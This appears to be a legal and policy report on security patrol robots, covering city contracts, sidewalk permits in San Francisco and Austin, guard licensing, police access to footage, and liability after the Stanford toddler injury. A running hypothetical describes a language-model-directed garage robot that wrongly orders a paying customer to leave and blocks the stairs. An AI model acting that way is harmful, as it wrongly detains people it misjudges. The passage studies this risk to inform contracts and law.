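Salem, Oregon, used three Daxbots for three months to deter trespassing in a downtown garage. The pilot ended in April 2026 because funding ran out, according to a city spokesperson. A police sergeant told 404 Media that complaints about the garage were "drastically down" since the robots had left, but that he could not tell whether traffic-calming devices or "residual results from the Daxbot patrols" had caused the drop. If a buyer takes a drop in complaints during a pilot as proof that the robots work, and a drop afterwards as proof that their effect lasts, no result could count against them.

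| Buyer | Agreement | Price | Robot's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntington Park | One K5 for three years | $240,000 | Police patrol of a park |
| San Antonio airport | One K5 for one year, dropped after a one-month test | $21,000 | Respond to door alarms |
| Dublin | Two K5s for two years; one ran for under ten months | $238,440 planned, $67,548 final | Deter crime and provide an emergency call point |
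| Salem | Three Daxbots for three months | $12 an hour | Deter trespassing in a garage |

Huntington Park agreed to pay $80,000 per robot per year, Dublin about $60,000 and San Antonio $21,000. Differences in options and working hours probably explain some of the gap. None of the four buyers in the table has produced a figure for crime prevented.

### What the count of 21 deployments can show

Proof News used news articles and inquiries to contract holders to count at least 21 deployments, at least 13 of which had ended. Most of the cancelled deployments were Knightscope's.

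The method does not support turning this count into a failure rate of 62 percent. Newspapers cover a robot when it arrives, when it has an accident such as falling into a fountain, and when a city gives up on it. A K5 that has patrolled the same warehouse parking lot since 2019 gets no coverage, so the count probably misses many deployments that lasted. It may also miss some that ended quietly, and several contract holders did not reply. News reports can also get details wrong. The article itself has DubBot patrolling a downtown park, where Dublin's robot never ran.

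A contract can also end without having failed. Huntington Park's lease would have ended after three years even if the police had been happy with the robot, and Salem ran out of money. The count is good evidence for the narrower claim that public buyers who try these robots often do not keep them, which matters to any city considering a multi-year contract.

The count does not measure crime, and better counting would not change that. To learn whether robots deter thieves, researchers would have to compare similar garages with and without them, or put a robot in and take it out on random weeks. Even then, one garage in a suburb with 89 thefts from vehicles a year would have too few thefts to show a difference. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Proof News that it was not clear that robots prevent or solve crimes better than people do, and called them "more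 optics than results". His doubt is well supported, but the quoted phrase goes further than the evidence, since nobody has measured the results.

### Gifts, pilots and the import ban

In May 2023 the Los Angeles City Council voted 8 to 4 to accept a Spot robot worth nearly $280,000 for the police, donated by the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a private charity that raises money for the department. The police said they wanted the robot for dangerous incidents, not for patrol. The council required them to report every quarter on how they used it.

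Purchasing rules mostly depend on price. Above one amount, staff must seek competing offers, and above a higher amount they need a council vote. A gift costs the city nothing at first, so nobody has to compare it with other products, and opponents cannot argue that the money would do more good elsewhere. The city pays for training, repairs and replacement later, as ordinary police spending. Donors also choose what to give, so a foundation can decide that a department should have a robot dog before any elected official has asked whether it needs one.

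Los Angeles held a public vote, and California's AB 481 would have required approval for a ground robot whether it was donated or purchased. Because the robot was a gift, the city accepted it without competitive bidding, but still debated it publicly. A city whose rules let a police chief accept equipment could skip both steps. The quarterly reports are a useful condition, but nobody is required to act on them. The council would have had more control if its permission had expired after a year unless members voted to renew it.

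Pilots also weaken review. A short, cheap trial can stay below the amount that requires a vote, and council members with doubts may let it through because it is temporary. The word "pilot" has no fixed meaning, though. San Antonio's lasted a month, while Dublin used the word for a two-year plan costing nearly $250,000. A pilot should have an end date, a question to answer and a person who must publish the answer, because otherwise it is an ordinary purchase that gets less scrutiny.

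In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of foreign-made mobile robots, and officials cited national security concerns about the machines' surveillance capabilities, 404 Media reported. The ban limits which robots cities and other buyers can purchase. The FCC can restrict imports because devices with radios generally need its authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

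The ban would not have affected any of the purchases above, since Knightscope, Daxbot and Boston Dynamics are American companies, although Hyundai of South Korea controls Boston Dynamics. It addresses the danger that a foreign government could see through a robot's cameras. What Huntington Park's own police and an American vendor could record about residents remains a matter for local law and the contract. The ban will also leave cities with fewer suppliers, so more cities may be told that only one company can sell what they want.

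### What the contracts contain

Huntington Park's order form is short because most of the terms are in a subscription agreement on Knightscope's website, and the form provides the equipment "exclusively subject to" that agreement. Knightscope's *Machine-as-a-Service Subscription Agreement* has changed over time. For example, the current version calls the buyer "Customer", while an older one used "Client". A court would normally apply the version in force at signing, unless the agreement lets the company amend it. A city that kept only a web address may have trouble proving what that version contained, so the clerk should attach a printed copy.

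Cobalt AI, another security robot company, also spreads its terms across several documents. Its *Customer Terms of Service* consists of master terms, an order form or statement of work, and a separate data processing agreement. Council members who see only the order form learn little beyond the price.

A contract should state who owns the recordings, who may see them, and whether the vendor may use them to improve its products. Vendor use matters more with language models, because pictures of real people in garages are useful for training and testing them. A city may accept a vendor using the footage to fix its robots' navigation but object to the vendor building a commercial product from pictures of residents.

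Under the data clause in a Knightscope subscription agreement, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Content Data Clause in Contracts*, the company may, "in its sole discretion, irrevocably delete" recordings after two weeks, but it does not have to. The clause saves Knightscope storage costs and does not limit copies that police have already downloaded, though press accounts of Huntington Park's robot mention two weeks' retention as if it were a privacy limit. The company may keep data for longer if the two sides agree on a fee. When the agreement ends, Knightscope may delete everything, and the client is "solely responsible" for downloading copies first.

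A city that wants both privacy and evidence should contractually require the vendor to delete routine footage by a fixed date and to keep footage of any incident, complaint or spoken order until the city allows its deletion.

The vendor of a rented robot can change its software remotely. Adam Pioth, who filmed the Daxbots at a Tempe business campus, noticed one day that they had stopped shouting that he was trespassing. Instead they would pause, look at him and roll on slowly. The new behavior sounds better, and the customer may have chosen it, but a regular visitor could learn of the change only by encountering the robot.

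The definitions in these contracts give vendors a lot of latitude. The *Robot Machine-as-a-Service (RMaaS) Terms* (2019) of Allied Universal, a large guard company, apply to "autonomous and/or remote-operated security equipment, hardware, software applications" and related services. This wording covers a robot that an employee drives, one that plays recordings and one that a language model directs. Knightscope's current agreement defines its services as equipment plus a web interface or mobile app that the company developed. That definition does not specify how the robot decides what to say.

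San Antonio's door alarms are a good model for performance targets because the airport could observe success directly. A contract for a garage robot could set targets for the share of scheduled hours patrolled, the time a dispatcher takes to answer the help button, and the share of alerts that turn out to be false. It could also let the city withhold part of the fee when the robot misses them. Arrests and tickets are bad targets because they are rare, and a vendor paid for them would have a reason to make the robot flag more people as suspicious.

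An **indemnity** is a promise to cover another party's losses when a third party sues. A city wants the vendor to indemnify it for injuries and wrongful orders, while the vendor wants the city to cover anything that results from the city's own instructions. With a scripted robot, responsibility is fairly clear, since someone can look up who wrote the trigger. With a language model, the vendor can argue that the city caused the harm by asking for a firm approach to trespassers, and the city can argue that the model misapplied a reasonable request. The contract should assign that risk in advance, preferably to the vendor, which chose the model and can test it. A small company's promise is worth only as much as its insurance, and Knightscope has made a net loss every year since it was founded in 2013, according to 404 Media.

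Dublin was able to end its two-year contract after ten months, but it had paid in advance and had to wait for a refund. A city should pay monthly, start paying for each robot only when it begins work, and keep the right to end the contract without giving a reason.

Companies sometimes advertise more than their contracts promise. Knightscope now sells its robots with an AI system called Signals and human supervisors, one of whom it calls "the accountable human in the loop". A purchasing officer can ask for a contract that requires this person, limits how many robots they watch at once, and makes them approve any order before a robot speaks it.

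### An overnight update

Suppose the robot in the garage example was scripted when the city signed the contract. It followed the five-minute rule and played a recorded warning. Six months later the vendor sends an update, and from then on a language model processes the camera images and chooses what the robot says and how it moves. The robot looks the same and the monthly fee does not change.

If the contract describes only equipment and an interface, the vendor could probably make this update without asking the city, which would still have the robot and screen it rented. The update would not trigger purchasing review either, because the city would spend no new money. If the vendor did charge for it, as Knightscope charged Huntington Park for optional packages, a fee of a few thousand dollars a year would be below the amount at which many cities require a vote.

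If the vendor's proposal described prerecorded messages and the contract made that proposal binding, the city's lawyer could argue that a robot that composes its own sentences is a different service. The lawyer could also argue that a model supplied by an outside company falls outside a definition limited to things the vendor developed, though the vendor would reply that the model merely works behind its own software. If the police ran the robot in California or New York, the laws described earlier might require a new vote or a new policy, but neither clearly covers a private firm hired by a city.

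The city's contract for the garage is with the security firm. The firm may rent the robot from a manufacturer, which may pay another company for the language model. That company could replace the model with a newer version without the security firm or the city noticing.

A short clause could prevent this. The security firm would agree to get the city's written approval before changing who or what chooses the robot's words or movements, and to bind its suppliers to the same rule. New model versions, new instructions to the model and additions to the list of permitted movements should all count as changes. Security fixes that don't affect speech or movement should be exempt, so that the approval process doesn't delay repairs that protect the public.

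The city also needs evidence before it approves the change. It could have the vendor run the old rule and the new model on the same few hundred recorded scenes from that garage and count how often each would have ordered a paying customer to leave. The model might do better, because a five-minute trigger treats every sleeping customer as a trespasser, while a model connected to the payment records might check whether the man needs help. The clause would let the city accept such an improvement and would require someone at city hall to sign for it.

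An ordinary performance clause would miss the mistaken order given to the man near the stairs, because nobody was arrested and nothing was stolen. If the contract rewarded the firm for the number of trespassers moved on, his case would count as a success, and a model that made the same mistake more often would look more productive. The contract would need to measure wrong orders, so someone would have to check a sample of the robot's encounters against the payment records.

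The two-week clause would hurt him too. If he complains on the sixteenth day and the city then cancels the contract, terms like Knightscope's would already have let the vendor delete the video, and the cancellation would let it delete the rest of the data. An investigator could still read a scripted robot's rule in its settings, but once a model's image and reply are deleted, the man's account of that night will be the only one left.

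## San Francisco and Austin: private security robots on public sidewalks

A city that rents a patrol robot can set terms in the contract. When a private landowner rents one, the city is not a party to the contract and can often regulate the robot only through its authority over the public sidewalk outside. San Francisco used that authority in 2017. In Austin in 2025, a security firm deployed robots without asking the city for permission, because no rule required it to.

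### The animal shelter's robot

The San Francisco SPCA, an animal welfare charity, occupies a whole block in the city's Mission District. In early November 2017 it began sending a leased K5 around its parking lot and the surrounding sidewalks, where homeless people had been living in tents. In the San Francisco Business Times article *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017), Jennifer Scarlett, the charity's president, said that needles, tents and bikes had made the sidewalks unusable. The robot cost about $6 an hour when the city's minimum wage was $14.

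Scarlett said that the encampments disappeared after the robot arrived and that thieves broke into fewer cars in the lot. She added that the robot was not clearly the cause, and she gave no figures. KTVU's *SF SPCA's robot security scaled back after criticism* found one tent left, across the street, where the robot did not go. This fits the suspicion that the robot only pushed people off its route, though one tent is weak evidence. Some of the campers fought back within about a week by throwing a tarp over the robot, knocking it down and smearing barbecue sauce on its sensors.

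Fran Taylor was walking her dog when the robot approached. The dog lunged and barked, and she yelled at the robot to stop, which it did about 10 feet away. She complained to the SPCA in writing that day and copied the mayor and members of the Board of Supervisors. She also thought the robot's route and cameras looked like an attack on people who were already struggling to survive in the city. The SPCA and Knightscope both denied that they meant to clear homeless people from the area, and said the robot was there to protect staff, visitors and animals. That may have been their aim, but Scarlett herself had listed the missing tents among the results.

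The city could enforce its permit rule without deciding who was right. On December 1 its public works department emailed the SPCA that the robot was using the public right-of-way "without a proper approval". Unless the charity got a permit or kept the robot off the sidewalk, it faced a penalty of up to $1,000 a day. It pulled the robot back to its own parking lot, where the permit rule did not apply.

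Publicity then led the SPCA to give up the robot. Scarlett reported messages inciting violence against the shelter and two acts of vandalism, according to Hoodline (2017). Fortune's *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (2017) reported that the SPCA had stopped using the robot by the middle of the month.

### Sidewalk laws and the robots they miss

That same December, San Francisco's supervisors passed a permit law for delivery robots. Supervisor Norman Yee had wanted to ban them, according to Said and Evangelista, in *San Francisco to robots*. The compromise, now in the City of San Francisco's public works code, allows three robots per company and nine citywide. The robots may not exceed 3 miles per hour, must yield to pedestrians and must have a human operator within 30 feet. They may run only in certain industrial districts, and their owners must report incidents every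 month. An industry spokesman compared the rules to early laws that required someone to walk in front of a car waving a red flag.

The law would not have covered the SPCA's robot. It defines a delivery device as one that people use "to transport items, products, or any other materials", and a K5 delivers nothing. Los Angeles has the same gap, since LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) cover vehicles meant to move goods. San Francisco therefore required a permit and a minder for delivery robots, but a security robot with cameras and a loudspeaker probably fell under the city's old ban on obstructing streets without permission, which has no provisions on speed or recording.

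Lawmakers tend to regulate whichever kind of robot has recently bothered them. In August 2026 the supervisors of San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, backed permits and emergency kill switches for commercial humanoid robots, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The K5 security robot has no arms or legs, so a rule limited to humanoids would not cover it. In Pleasanton, across the bay, Daxbots are assessing hundreds of streets. Trujano (2026), in *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*, reported that a resident looking for privacy rules on the fleet found essentially none. By contrast, a 2018 Arizona bill gave autonomous robots the same rights as pedestrians, according to Phoenix New Times' *Uncanny Valley*.

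San Francisco closed this regulatory gap two years after the SPCA dispute. *Ordinance No. 291-19* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019) requires a permit for any "emerging technology" device on the sidewalk, and its examples include powered devices used for "data gathering". Security robots easily fit that description, at least while regulators still consider them new.

The applicant pays a review fee, submits a privacy policy and posts notices at the site for 20 days for public comment. A permit lasts up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length. The device may not exceed 3 miles per hour and must carry the operator's contact details. It must move out of an accessible route when a pedestrian is present, and it may not impede anyone entering or leaving a building. Operating without a permit can cost $1,000 a day. When the pilot ends, the company must hand over its safety and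 performance data, and the city must publish its own evaluation, which Dublin, Ohio, was not required to do when it tried its K5.

The movement rules work well whether a person, a script or a language model directs the robot, because an inspector can see whether it blocked a doorway without knowing what put it there. The ordinance does not limit what a device may say, and applicants must provide technical specifications and stopping instructions but not what generates the robot's speech. However, the public works director can attach any condition that protects public safety and welfare, so the director could, without a new law, forbid a security robot to order people off a public sidewalk.

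### Austin's "City property"

CTX Patrol, an Austin security company, runs Daxbots in several parts of the city. The best known, Palmer, works in the Windsor Park neighborhood. In *The smiling robot on Austin’s streets hides real dangers*, an October 2025 opinion column in the Austin American-Statesman, Cody Copeland quoted the company's director of operations calling the robot "essentially a mobile camera." Copeland reported that CTX Patrol had not needed authorization from city hall.

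Accounts differ on how public Palmer's patrol area is. Copeland described a robot patrolling a block, and a neighbor told him she had seen it knocked over and hit by cars. Daxbot's *AI-powered security robots patrolling Austin neighborhoods* (2025), the maker's summary of a local television report, placed it on a commercial lot. According to the summary, the robot once alerted its operators to an armed trespasser at the apartment complex next door, so officers arrived with a plan. This incident is the best argument for such robots, though the account comes from the company that sells them. It also means that the robot watches people well beyond its customer's property.

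Austin had one rule that might have applied. Section 6 of the Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) bars the city from using face recognition for policing or surveillance, and bars private corporations from using it "on City property". Daxbots come ready for face recognition software. A company representative told Copeland that this one did not have it, but nobody outside the company is required to check. When Copeland asked whether the rule covered Palmer, a city spokesperson replied that sidewalks and streets do not count as city property under the resolution.

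That reading is defensible, though it surprises most people. San Francisco's ordinance, for example, names "City property" and the public right-of-way separately, which suggests that municipal lawyers treat the terms as different. The result in Austin is still odd, because a firm may not scan faces in a city library but may do so on the sidewalk outside. Even where the resolution applies, it is weak against companies because it instructs the city manager and sets no fine. Copeland proposed banning automated face recognition by private companies in the public right-of-way, with fines set as a percentage of revenue.

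### What a guard may do, and who counts as one

Private guards have few powers that other people lack. They act for the property owner, so they can ask someone to leave the owner's land and call the police if the person refuses. This authority does not extend to public sidewalks, so the SPCA could not lawfully have ordered the campers to leave, whether through a guard or a robot.

Detention is a narrower power. In California, anyone may arrest a person who commits an offense in their presence, but must then hand that person to the police without needless delay. Texas limits such arrests to felonies and offenses against the public peace, and ordinary trespass is usually neither. Many states also let shops briefly hold a suspected shoplifter. A guard who goes beyond these powers risks a lawsuit for false imprisonment. When a man knocked over a K5 outside Knightscope's office in 2017, an employee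 detained him until officers came, according to the Mountain View Voice.

In a video shown on *America's Funniest Home Videos*, one of the robots at a Tempe business campus demanded that an onlooker "leave the premises", 404 Media reported. Another evening, two of the robots there told three young men on motorized boards that they were trespassing.

Under the Arizona statute reproduced by the City of Phoenix, a person trespasses by knowingly staying unlawfully after "a reasonable request to leave" from an officer, the owner or another person in lawful control, or after reasonable notice against entry. If a guard speaks through the robot, a person has made the request. A recording works more like a sign, and a court could treat it as notice. A sentence that a language model composed on the spot is harder to classify, because nobody with control of the land chose to make that request of that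 visitor, although the owner did put the robot there to make requests. The owner's best argument is that the model is a tool. FindLaw reasons this way about an Arizona delivery robot at a police scene, but its example is a human who intentionally programs or orders the robot to interfere.

Visitors to a campus that is open to the public usually have permission to be there, so a robot that accuses them of trespassing is often wrong, but the accusation can still have consequences. The City of Tempe's *Authority to Arrest for Trespass* form lets property owners authorize police in advance to arrest people who are not there for lawful business and who ignore an instruction or a notice. After police told Adam Pioth, who filmed the Tempe robots, not to return, he planned to watch them from a public path instead.

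Most states license security companies and register individual guards. California, for instance, checks a new guard's criminal record and requires a course on the power to arrest. Texas law covers any business that contracts to provide a guard or street patrol service, including one that watches for unauthorized activity on private property, so it should also cover a firm that does this work with robots. California's definition depends partly on supplying a guard or other person, so a robot rental company has more room to argue that it needs no license there. However, the definition also covers those who perform a guard's service themselves.

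The remote operator is the harder case. In Tempe, the robots acted partly on their own, and staff at Daxbot's Oregon headquarters took over for what the company called "higher decisions". US 105 quoted a Daxbot salesman describing a control center for Austin with nine or 12 camera feeds on one large screen. Daxbot's *Austin Security Robots for 24/7 Property Patrol* advertises voice warnings "to check if people belong on-site", with staff verifying an incident before escalating it. An Oregon employee who questions someone in an Austin parking lot is doing a guard's work in Texas. It is unclear whether that employee needs a Texas registration, because legislators wrote these laws with on-site guards in mind.

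If the robot plays a recording or a language model speaks, there is no individual to register and no criminal record to check, but other parts of the licensing system still matter. The state trains guards to know when they may not detain someone, and it can revoke the registration of a guard who detains someone unlawfully. The nearest equivalents for a model-directed robot are to test how often it orders out people who have a right to stay, and to put the company's own license at risk if the results are bad. A license condition would also apply on private lots, where there is no city contract to impose such requirements.

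### When the footage reaches the police

The Fourth Amendment does not bind businesses, so a private firm can record everyone who passes and follow one of them around a parking lot without any suspicion. Laws like the POST Act do not cover the firm either, and its logs are generally not public records. The firm would lose some of this freedom if a court found that it was acting for the police, which could happen if officers told it where to send its robots and whom to film.

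Some Fourth Amendment limits apply again when a security firm gives its robots' footage to police. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen, but needed their own justification to go further. By that reasoning, police may watch a clip that a firm volunteers, but need a subpoena or a warrant if the firm refuses. The law is less clear when a firm with robots on many blocks offers its whole archive, because *Carpenter* limited how police could compel a phone company to produce location records, and this firm would be giving up its footage voluntarily.

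Local law can be stricter. Austin's 2020 resolution covers "information obtained from" face recognition as well as the software itself. If a robot company ran its own video through such software and gave the police a name, the police could not use it in an investigation unless the city manager approved the use and reported it to the council. The rule still has to be enforced, however. According to the Statesman column, some Austin officers had evaded the ban by asking police in neighboring Leander to run images for them.

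In April 2026 the city went further and passed a surveillance ordinance 10–0, according to the council tracker Y'ALL, City Hall (2026). The February resolution directing staff to draft it, the Austin City Council's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), called for a council vote before a department agrees with an outsider to use surveillance technology "or the information it provides". Under that wording, a standing link from CTX Patrol's cameras to the police would need a vote, but sharing one video file after a burglary probably would not. The council amended the ordinance before passing it, so its final wording may differ. The ordinance binds only city departments, so CTX Patrol can go on filming as before.

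Prosecutors must also give defendants any favorable evidence that the government holds. This duty does not cover recordings that stayed with the security company. If officers collect only the 30 seconds in which a man seems to refuse an order, the hour of footage that explains his behavior may remain on a private server until the company deletes it.

### If the garage firm is simply a private firm

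If a court treats the security firm in the garage example as an ordinary business rather than an arm of the city, the man asleep by the stairs is still there lawfully because he has paid. Being told otherwise does not make him a trespasser. The firm might argue that the order withdrew his permission to stay, but a guard who wrongly tells someone he is trespassing has not decided to withdraw permission, since she thinks he never had it. The same is true when the announcement is a recording or is based on a model's guess from a picture.

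Blocking the stairs puts the firm in a weaker legal position than the police would be in. An officer who makes a reasonable mistake about an offense may still have acted lawfully, but a private person who arrests someone for a minor offense generally has to be right that it happened. There was no offense here, so if the robot did detain the man, the detention had no legal basis, whether an employee, a script or a model chose the robot's position. This rule suits model-directed robots better than the test for police force does, because no one has to decide how a reasonable officer would have interpreted the camera image. Injury law would determine what the firm would owe him.

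The firm could also call the police and pass on the model's note, "man camping near stairwell". Officers need their own reasonable suspicion to stop the man, and courts usually trust a named witness more than an anonymous tip. But this caller saw nothing and is repeating a sentence written by software. A careful officer would ask whether anyone had looked at the payment records. When it calls, the firm should have to say whether a person has checked the claim.

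If the man gives up and walks out to the street with the robot behind him, the firm's authority over him ends at the property line. In San Francisco, the robot would need a permit to follow him and would have to move out of his way. In Austin, it could follow him along the sidewalk and keep filming.

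## The Stanford Shopping Center injury: who is liable

Permits, licenses and disclosure laws do little to settle who pays when a patrol robot hurts someone. The best-known injury happened in July 2016 at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, where a K5 collided with a 16-month-old boy.

### Two accounts of a few seconds

The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, told a local television station that the robot hit her son's head and knocked him face down, then kept moving and ran over his right foot. The foot swelled but did not break, according to *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Farber, 2016). Teng also said a security guard had told her that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier.

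According to Knightscope's own account, published on July 13 (Knightscope, 2016), the boy left his guardians and ran toward the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front corner, the robot stopped, and he fell. The robot resumed its patrol once the adults had picked him up. The company acknowledged a scrape and a bruise, apologized for a "freakish accident" and invited the family to its headquarters. It added that its K5s had operated for more than 35,000 hours with no earlier reported incident.

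The accounts conflict on whether the robot stopped, which would matter a great deal in court. Knightscope said that the sensors registered no vibration and that the motors did not fault as they would if the robot met an obstacle, presumably meaning that it had not rolled over anything. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) took this statement as an admission that the sensors had failed to register an obstacle correctly. Both interpretations are possible, because a 300-pound machine might cross a toddler's foot without its motors straining. Knightscope had the sensor data but published only a summary. The shopping center suspended its robots pending an investigation.

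### Almost no case law

No lawsuit by the family is publicly known, and no American court appears to have ruled on an injury caused by a patrol robot. Knightscope's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2022 warns investors that its robots work in places "prone to collisions" and that an injury could lead to litigation. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), filed in May, reports no litigation that the company considered material, which does not rule out small claims or private settlements. Money is probably much of the reason no suit is known, since damages for a bruised foot would be far smaller than the fees of the expert witnesses needed to argue about sensors.

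The closest case involves a delivery robot. In September 2023 Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University, waited for a Starship Technologies robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down. According to the police report described in *Can You Believe It?* (Carey, 2026), it reversed into her again while she was on the ground. Perez is suing Starship for negligence and for selling a defective product (Fox 10 Phoenix, *Robot delivery gone wrong*, 2026). She is also suing an unnamed remote operator, who she says either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Starship blames her own negligence, earlier injuries and a third party.

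Arizona requires delivery companies to have an agent who monitors the robot and can take control, so Perez has a person to sue. But she has to allege two different mistakes by that person because she couldn't tell from the sidewalk whether a person or the software was steering. Her case had produced no reported ruling by late July 2026.

Other robot lawsuits concern data. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* described two class actions over biometric information. Anyone hurt by a patrol robot must therefore rely on general injury law, which offers several ways to seek compensation.

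### Negligence, and the employer who pays for it

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. California's version, quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) analysis, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves. An injured person has to prove four things:

1. The defendant owed them a duty of care.
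2. The defendant fell short of it.
3. That failure caused the injury.
4. The injury did measurable harm.

At Stanford, the first, third and fourth steps would have been fairly easy for the family, but the second would have been harder. They could have argued that nobody should run a 300-pound machine among toddlers without someone walking beside it. If the guard's remark was true, it would have helped their case a great deal, because the shopping center would have kept using the robot after learning that it had injured a child. The boy's running would not have counted against him, since California treats children under five as incapable of negligence. A jury could still have blamed his parents in part, which would have reduced the compensation for pain and distress.

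An employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This matters because a guard or remote operator rarely has enough money to pay a judgment. A business that hires an independent firm is usually not liable for that firm's negligence, but an owner who opens a building to the public cannot hand off every duty to keep it safe.

Both rules require that a person was careless. Courts sometimes relax this requirement through *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer negligence when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. Legal scholars have proposed adapting the doctrine to robots. The injured person would have to show that the robot hurt them and that they had behaved sensibly, and the company would then have to produce data showing that its robot was not at fault. Under this proposal, Knightscope would have had to release more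 than a summary after the Stanford injury.

### Product liability for a machine that learns

Product liability is often easier for victims because it depends mostly on the product rather than the maker's conduct. The defect can be in manufacturing (a fault in one unit, such as a loose sensor), design (a fault in every unit), or warnings (a failure to tell users about a danger they would not expect). In California, companies that rent out products are liable like sellers, so Knightscope's rental model would not have protected it.

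States differ on how a victim can prove a design defect. Many require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design. In California, the victim need only show that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The toddler's family could have argued that a robot working near small children needs a bumper that stops it on any contact, and Knightscope would have had to show why one wasn't needed.

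Courts generally treat the code inside a machine as part of the machine, but they have been reluctant to call information or freestanding software a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, product claims over a robot's movements are easier to bring than claims over what it says. The company that supplied the language model can also rely on a rule that usually protects the maker of a sound general-purpose component from liability when someone else builds it into a dangerous product, unless the maker helped design that product.

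Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, makers and users of an AI system may not argue as a defense that it caused the harm autonomously. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the law applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI, which includes the model company, the robot maker, the security firm and the city. Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) called it "a simple but powerful guardrail". The law is less powerful than that suggests, because defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. It also does not create a right to compensation, so the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect.

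### Suing a city

American governments are immune from injury suits except where they have agreed to allow them, and each state sets its own exceptions. In California, someone with an injury claim against a city must usually present it to the city within six months. The city is generally liable for its employees' carelessness, but not for their policy choices. It is probably protected when it decides to put robots in a garage, but not when an employee carelessly drives one into a customer.

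Texas restricts suits against cities more tightly. A city can be liable when an employee negligently operates motor-driven equipment, but damages are capped at $250,000 per person, and the state does not allow suits against cities for false imprisonment. The equipment rule seems to fit robots, but it applies only if a negligent employee would be personally liable. If a language model chose the robot's movement, the city's lawyer will question whether any employee was negligent.

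### Section 1983 and qualified immunity

Section 1983, a federal civil rights law from 1871, lets people sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting with government authority. It would not have helped the Stanford toddler, because the robot patrolled a private shopping center. Nobody suggests that the collision was deliberate either, and carelessness alone does not violate the Fourth Amendment.

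When someone sues an individual officer, the usual obstacle is qualified immunity. The officer does not pay unless the conduct violated a "clearly established" right, which generally means that an earlier court had ruled against very similar conduct. Isaacs and colleagues use *Baxter v. Bracey* (2018), a federal appeals case, to show how similar the conduct must be. An earlier decision had established that police may not release a dog on a suspect who is lying down, but that did not help a man who was sitting with his hands raised when police released a dog on him. Officers could likewise distinguish earlier cases by pointing to a robot's new sensor or new way of blocking a corridor, so the first people such a robot harms will probably lose their suits against officers.

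Plaintiffs who win on other points can also still face an immunity defense. Police Magazine's *Supreme Court Makes It Easier to Sue Police for Excessive Force* (2021) reported that the Supreme Court let Roxanne Torres pursue her claim in *Torres v. Madrid*, but the Court left the officers free to claim immunity afterwards.

Cities have no qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. That can be an ordinance, a decision by an official with final authority, or a practice so common that leaders must have known of it, but not one employee's mistake. Failing to train staff can also qualify, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk. Proving that usually requires a pattern of similar violations, which a new robot program does not have.

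Private firms acting for a government can also be sued under Section 1983. The Supreme Court denied qualified immunity to guards at a privately run prison in *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), so a security firm would probably not have it either. Most courts, however, extend the policy requirement to such firms.

### The proposals in *Regulating Police Robots*

Isaacs and colleagues divide liability according to what went wrong. If police use a working robot for a harmful purpose, they should be liable as though the robot were their agent. The vendor should also be liable if it could have foreseen the misuse and left out a safeguard, such as a lock on the weapon. If police give the robot a proper task and it malfunctions, courts should presume that the vendor is at fault, unless police used it for something it was not built for or in a place where a malfunction was especially dangerous (their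 example is the K5 in the crowded Times Square station). If the robot carries out a proper task in an unexpected and harmful way, perhaps the vendor should be liable for an unsafe product and the police for not supervising it.

Isaacs and colleagues also want operators' liability to rise with the robot's autonomy. Scholars of self-driving cars usually recommend the reverse, because the passenger controls nothing and the car may drive better than a person. Isaacs and colleagues reply that police work involves judging whether people are suspicious or dangerous, and in 2023 they knew of no evidence that robots did this better than officers. They want departments to have a financial reason not to automate this work.

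The reasoning is good, but the line is hard to apply. Automatic braking makes a robot both more autonomous and safer, and a department should not pay more for using it. Isaacs and colleagues accept automated patrol routes and object only to automating higher-level judgments, but a robot that decides to wait at the foot of a staircase is navigating and detaining someone at once. Police also may not feel the incentive, because cities usually pay judgments against their officers, as Isaacs and colleagues acknowledge.

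Isaacs and colleagues expect many victims to lose in court, so they propose a compensation fund modeled on the federal vaccine injury program. Vendors and buyers would pay a tax on each robot, and victims would claim from the fund without proving fault or overcoming qualified immunity. Regulators would set the tax for each product based on its features, safeguards and past claims, so a dangerous robot would cost more to own. As an alternative, they propose government-run insurance, like the insurance on bank deposits.

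The vaccine program spreads the cost of a few injuries over a vast number of doses, but there are few patrol robots. A $500 annual tax on 1,000 robots would raise $500,000, and a single spinal injury could cost several times that. The fund would also cover only police robots, so neither the Stanford toddler nor the customer of a privately run garage could claim from it. A fund for all patrol robots would be larger and fairer, but qualified immunity is one of the main reasons for having a fund, and private operators don't have it.

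### The garage, route by route

In the garage example, the man asleep near the stairs has so far only been given a wrong order and had his exit blocked. To test every route to liability, suppose that the stairs were the only way out and that he broke his wrist squeezing past the robot. For the Section 1983 claims, also suppose that a court treats the security firm as acting for the city. Each box in the table gives the fault he must prove, then the likely obstacle.

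| Claim and defendant | Teleoperated | Scripted | Model-directed |
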